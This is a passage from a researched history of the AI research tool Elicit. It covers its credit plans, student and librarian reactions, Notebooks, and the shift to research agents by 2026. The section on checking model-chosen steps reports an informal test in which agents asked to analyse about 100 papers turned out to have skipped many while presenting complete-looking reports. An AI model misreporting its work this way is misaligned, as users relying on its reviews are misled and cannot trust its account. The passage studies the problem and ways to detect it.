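The credit system drew clearer criticism. In an undated guide from the credit period, librarians at Queen Margaret University in Edinburgh described the free plan as "essentially a free trial". They listed as disadvantages that users received the 5,000 free credits only once and that free users could not export their results. They said a search used about 200 credits, well above the average Elicit had announced, so the free credits covered only about 25 searches. They also warned that a list of concepts might include claims generated by a language model when Elicit found no paper to support them.

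The only study of users from this period, *Student Experiences of Using Elicit for Literature Reviews* (Wolstenholme, Wardale and colleagues, 2024), asked six students at Sheffield Hallam University in England to try Elicit on a real assignment. Five then joined a focus group in March 2024, and the sixth gave an interview in April. Only one of the six had heard of Elicit before. The students found it useful for a basic overview of a topic but weaker on niche subjects and on questions that cross two fields. One objected that a single sentence was not enough to summarize a paper. They trusted Elicit more than ChatGPT, which was known for inventing references, but thought that was an easy standard to meet.

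The students disagreed about whether Elicit saved time. The interviewee called it "a lifesaver", while a member of the focus group didn't expect ever to use it. Most thought it had fairly limited value for writing a literature review. Five of the six had never seen the original Elicit, so they couldn't judge whether the new version was better or worse. Wolstenholme and colleagues suspected that some students lacked enough time or support to discover all the features.

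Elicit abolished credits on 25 July 2024. Everyone could now search without limit, and free users could chat with or summarize four papers at a time as often as they liked. Elicit said it wanted to make research "more unbounded" and did not mention complaints, but the change dealt with the Edinburgh librarians' main objection. The old free allowance ran out after between 50 and 166 answers in added columns. Free users could now add two columns to a table, and Elicit stated no limit on the number of tables.

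Some restrictions remained, and others replaced credits. Exporting still required a subscription. Free users could have only two columns at a time and could extract data from only about ten uploaded PDFs a month. The technology site Neowin called the free plan "now unlimited", which was true of searching but not of extraction. Subscribers who had bought extra credits received the value of any unused ones as a discount on their next payment.

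The students in Sheffield had also complained that Elicit gave them no information about the quality of its sources. Elicit added a filter for journal quality in June 2024, but this can't have been a response to their complaint, because Byun had already told Tay's audience in February that a journal filter was planned.

### Reactions to Notebooks

Tay called the notebook "particularly fascinating" after Byun's webinar, which 68 people attended. He had seen it demonstrated but had not yet used it. His university then began a one-month trial of Elicit and promised to share the outcome, but does not seem to have published it.

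Wake Forest University in North Carolina ran a second trial, giving its staff and students the paid version from 22 January to 31 May 2024, a period that included the first two months of Notebooks. The library invited feedback, but ZSR Library's *Elicit Trial for Spring 2024* (2024) has only two comments, one from someone who would miss the demonstration and the other the library's reply. On Product Hunt, a site where people discuss new software, the listing for Elicit Notebooks attracted 12 followers and apparently no comments.

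The remaining source is a video that GoTranscript transcribed. The speaker mentions both notebooks and credits, which dates the video to between March and July 2024. He was a paying user and considered Elicit "so powerful", but said some of its most useful features were hidden in a "maze of options". His complaint fits a design that left users to choose every step.

Elicit's emails are better evidence of what annoyed users, although they give only the company's version. Two weeks after the launch, Elicit announced that users could delete a step and edit a query, "based on your feedback". Until then, users had to add another search to the page or start a new notebook to reword a question, and Byun admitted that the extra steps cluttered the page. Literature searches usually take several attempts, so pages filled up quickly. The change made notebooks tidier but the record less complete, because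 Elicit could not restore a deleted step and the user had to run it again. A week later, Elicit let users delete whole notebooks.

From 27 September 2024 users could share a notebook, and from 2 December they could send a link to people without an Elicit account. Elicit recommended this over sending a spreadsheet, because a colleague could click any answer in the table and see the supporting quotation in the paper, though they could not edit anything. Sharing let people use notebooks as Latent Space's hosts had imagined, but it is unclear how many users had asked for it.

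### Growth

Elicit had 200,000 monthly users at the relaunch, and its annual revenue rate was $1 million four months after subscriptions began. These figures might look like evidence that users preferred the new design.

The user figure describes the original Elicit because it counts people who joined before the change. Byun gave the same round number, 200,000, at Tay's webinar five months later. That shows no sign of growth, but the figures are so rough that the number of users could have risen or fallen considerably in between. Users also could not show a preference for the old version by staying on it, because Elicit had planned to close it within weeks.

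The revenue figure shows that some people found the new version worth paying for, but the original had been free, so any subscriptions would have counted as growth. Subscribers may have been paying for better answers from GPT-4, for more credits, or to keep a tool they already relied on. Elicit also reached $1 million before it released Notebooks to everyone, so the figure can't be used to judge them. Comparing the designs would require data such as the share of users who returned each month under each one, which Elicit has not published.

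### How notebooks lost their place

Notebooks were still the centre of the product at the end of 2024, and Elicit (2024) put them first in its holiday email about the year's improvements. Within weeks it released two products that worked differently. The Systematic Review workflow, which had a set order of steps, came out on 24 January 2025. Research Reports followed on 14 February. The user only had to enter a question, and Elicit searched, screened and extracted data from dozens of papers and wrote an overview in several minutes. Elicit described the two as the same process with different amounts of manual control.

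Elicit doesn't seem to have announced when notebooks stopped being the main interface, but an email and changes to its help site narrow the date. The undated email, from 2025, describes a new starting box in which users typed a question and chose a report, a systematic review or a list of papers. It doesn't mention notebooks, and it must be later than 14 February because it lists reports. An early help index, Elicit's *Getting started*, included the articles "Building Your First Notebook" and "Notebook History". A later version omitted the first and replaced the second with "Workflow History". Notebooks therefore probably stopped being the main interface between mid-February and early October 2025, about a year to eighteen months after their launch.

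On 8 October, Elicit released a new Find Papers. It showed up to 500 papers for a query, automatically created columns to suit the question, and let users chat with as many papers as they wanted, whereas notebooks had allowed at most eight. Elicit said the aim was to make finding and understanding papers simpler and faster. The new tool combined search, columns and chat, so a user with a single question had little need to chain steps.

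Listing concepts, the most original of Elicit's 2023 workflows, disappeared even more quietly. Elicit renamed it "Summarize Concepts" at some point and did not include it among the tools it later moved into its agent.

By then the company was well into another rebuild. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a June 2026 interview with both founders on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Byun said that work on infrastructure for agents had begun in March or April 2025. That was only a year after Notebooks came out. In the same interview, Stuhlmüller briefly traced the product's history from paper search to systematic reviews to agents, without mentioning notebooks.

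Elicit released its first research agents in December 2025 and put the Research Agent at the centre of its homepage on 24 March 2026. Users could now ask a question without first choosing a workflow, and the agent would search papers and other sources, combine the evidence and take follow-up questions. Elicit justified the change by saying that research is "not a series of disconnected searches", the same argument it had made for Notebooks two years earlier. This time a language model would connect the searches, as Stuhlmüller had expected.

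On 30 September 2026 Elicit merged Find Papers, Extract Data and Chat with Papers into the agent. The first two became skills, which are procedures the agent can run when a task needs them. Earlier that month, Elicit had begun letting subscribers to its higher plans write their own skills and share them with colleagues. These are close to the shareable templates that Stuhlmüller had hoped notebooks would have. Users can now start an agent session, a report or a systematic review from the homepage.

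The fate of saved notebooks is less certain. Elicit keeps old sessions of the three discontinued tools in a list called Recents, and to continue one, users must carry it into a new agent session. Elicit did not mention notebooks in its announcement, and its current help index has no article on them. Since "Notebook History" became "Workflow History" and then "Session History", old notebooks may well be in Recents too. But there is no public confirmation of this, or of whether a notebook with several searches still opens as one page.

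Metering also returned in 2026. Each subscription now includes a monthly pool of usage shared by agent sessions, reports and systematic reviews. Elicit explained that an agent's work varies too much for a fixed count of workflows to make sense. That is reasonable, but the pool makes costs harder to predict than credits did. In 2024 a user could look up the approximate price of a column, whereas no action now uses a fixed amount. A user who reaches the limit can still find papers. Chat was unlimited from July 2024, but questions about papers now go through the agent and count against the pool.

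### Checking steps that a model chose

The founders still want people to be able to check how an answer came about. Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution about an informal test in which his team asked several agents, including Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. The team then asked how many papers each had actually analysed. The typical reply was an apology and an admission that it had not done all 100. He didn't give results for each system. He attributed the problem to developers training models on their final output, because a report on 30 papers can look just like one on 100.

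Elicit's solution is a small programming language. The agent writes a program in it, such as one that screens every paper and then extracts data from those that pass, and Elicit's software runs the program exactly as written. Smaller models do the individual screenings and extractions. Byun said that with 10,000 documents, number 9,999 gets the same treatment as number 5. A fixed program can guarantee that no paper is skipped, an advantage over an agent that only reports having read them all. But the program may still be a poor way to answer the question, and the model may still misread a paper.

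Notebook users knew why each step was there because they had added it, but users of an agent have to work this out afterwards. For this, Stuhlmüller puts more weight on a model's tool calls, the recorded actions by which it searches or opens a file, than on its written thoughts. He doesn't think users should rely on those thoughts, since developers may hide them and they may not be trustworthy anyway. A reader who can see from the tool calls that a model never opened a paper's methods section knows not to trust its verdict on the methods. Stuhlmüller was talking about models in general. For its own agent, Elicit promises a "transparent methods trail" and a citation for each sentence.

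The founders learned early that reading such a trail from start to finish is a slow way to find mistakes and doesn't scale. They learned this from the Interactive Composition Explorer, a tool Ought built around 2021, by Byun's recollection, for viewing everything a language model had done in a long chain of steps. Byun now prefers separate tests of the result, such as whether its claims contradict each other and how much the conclusion changes when an input changes. Stuhlmüller would like answers to come with "certificates" of this kind, like a proof that a mathematician can check, but he considers the idea very underdeveloped outside mathematics.

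Librarians contributing to the UBC Wiki, at the University of British Columbia in Canada, found Elicit's summaries satisfactory but said it was unclear what happened inside its "black box", and advised against using it as the only tool for a systematic review. They were discussing Elicit's systematic review product, which gives users more control than the agent does. Users set the screening criteria and can examine each stage, and since April 2026 Elicit has added quotations and reasons for excluding papers.

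Stuhlmüller's example of a hard case is asking whether any paper refutes a given claim. If one does, the agent can cite it and the user can read it. If none does, the only evidence is a search thorough enough to have found such a paper. Notebook users ran those searches themselves and knew what they had tried, but an agent's user has to judge from the record whether the model searched well enough, which takes much the same expertise as planning the search.
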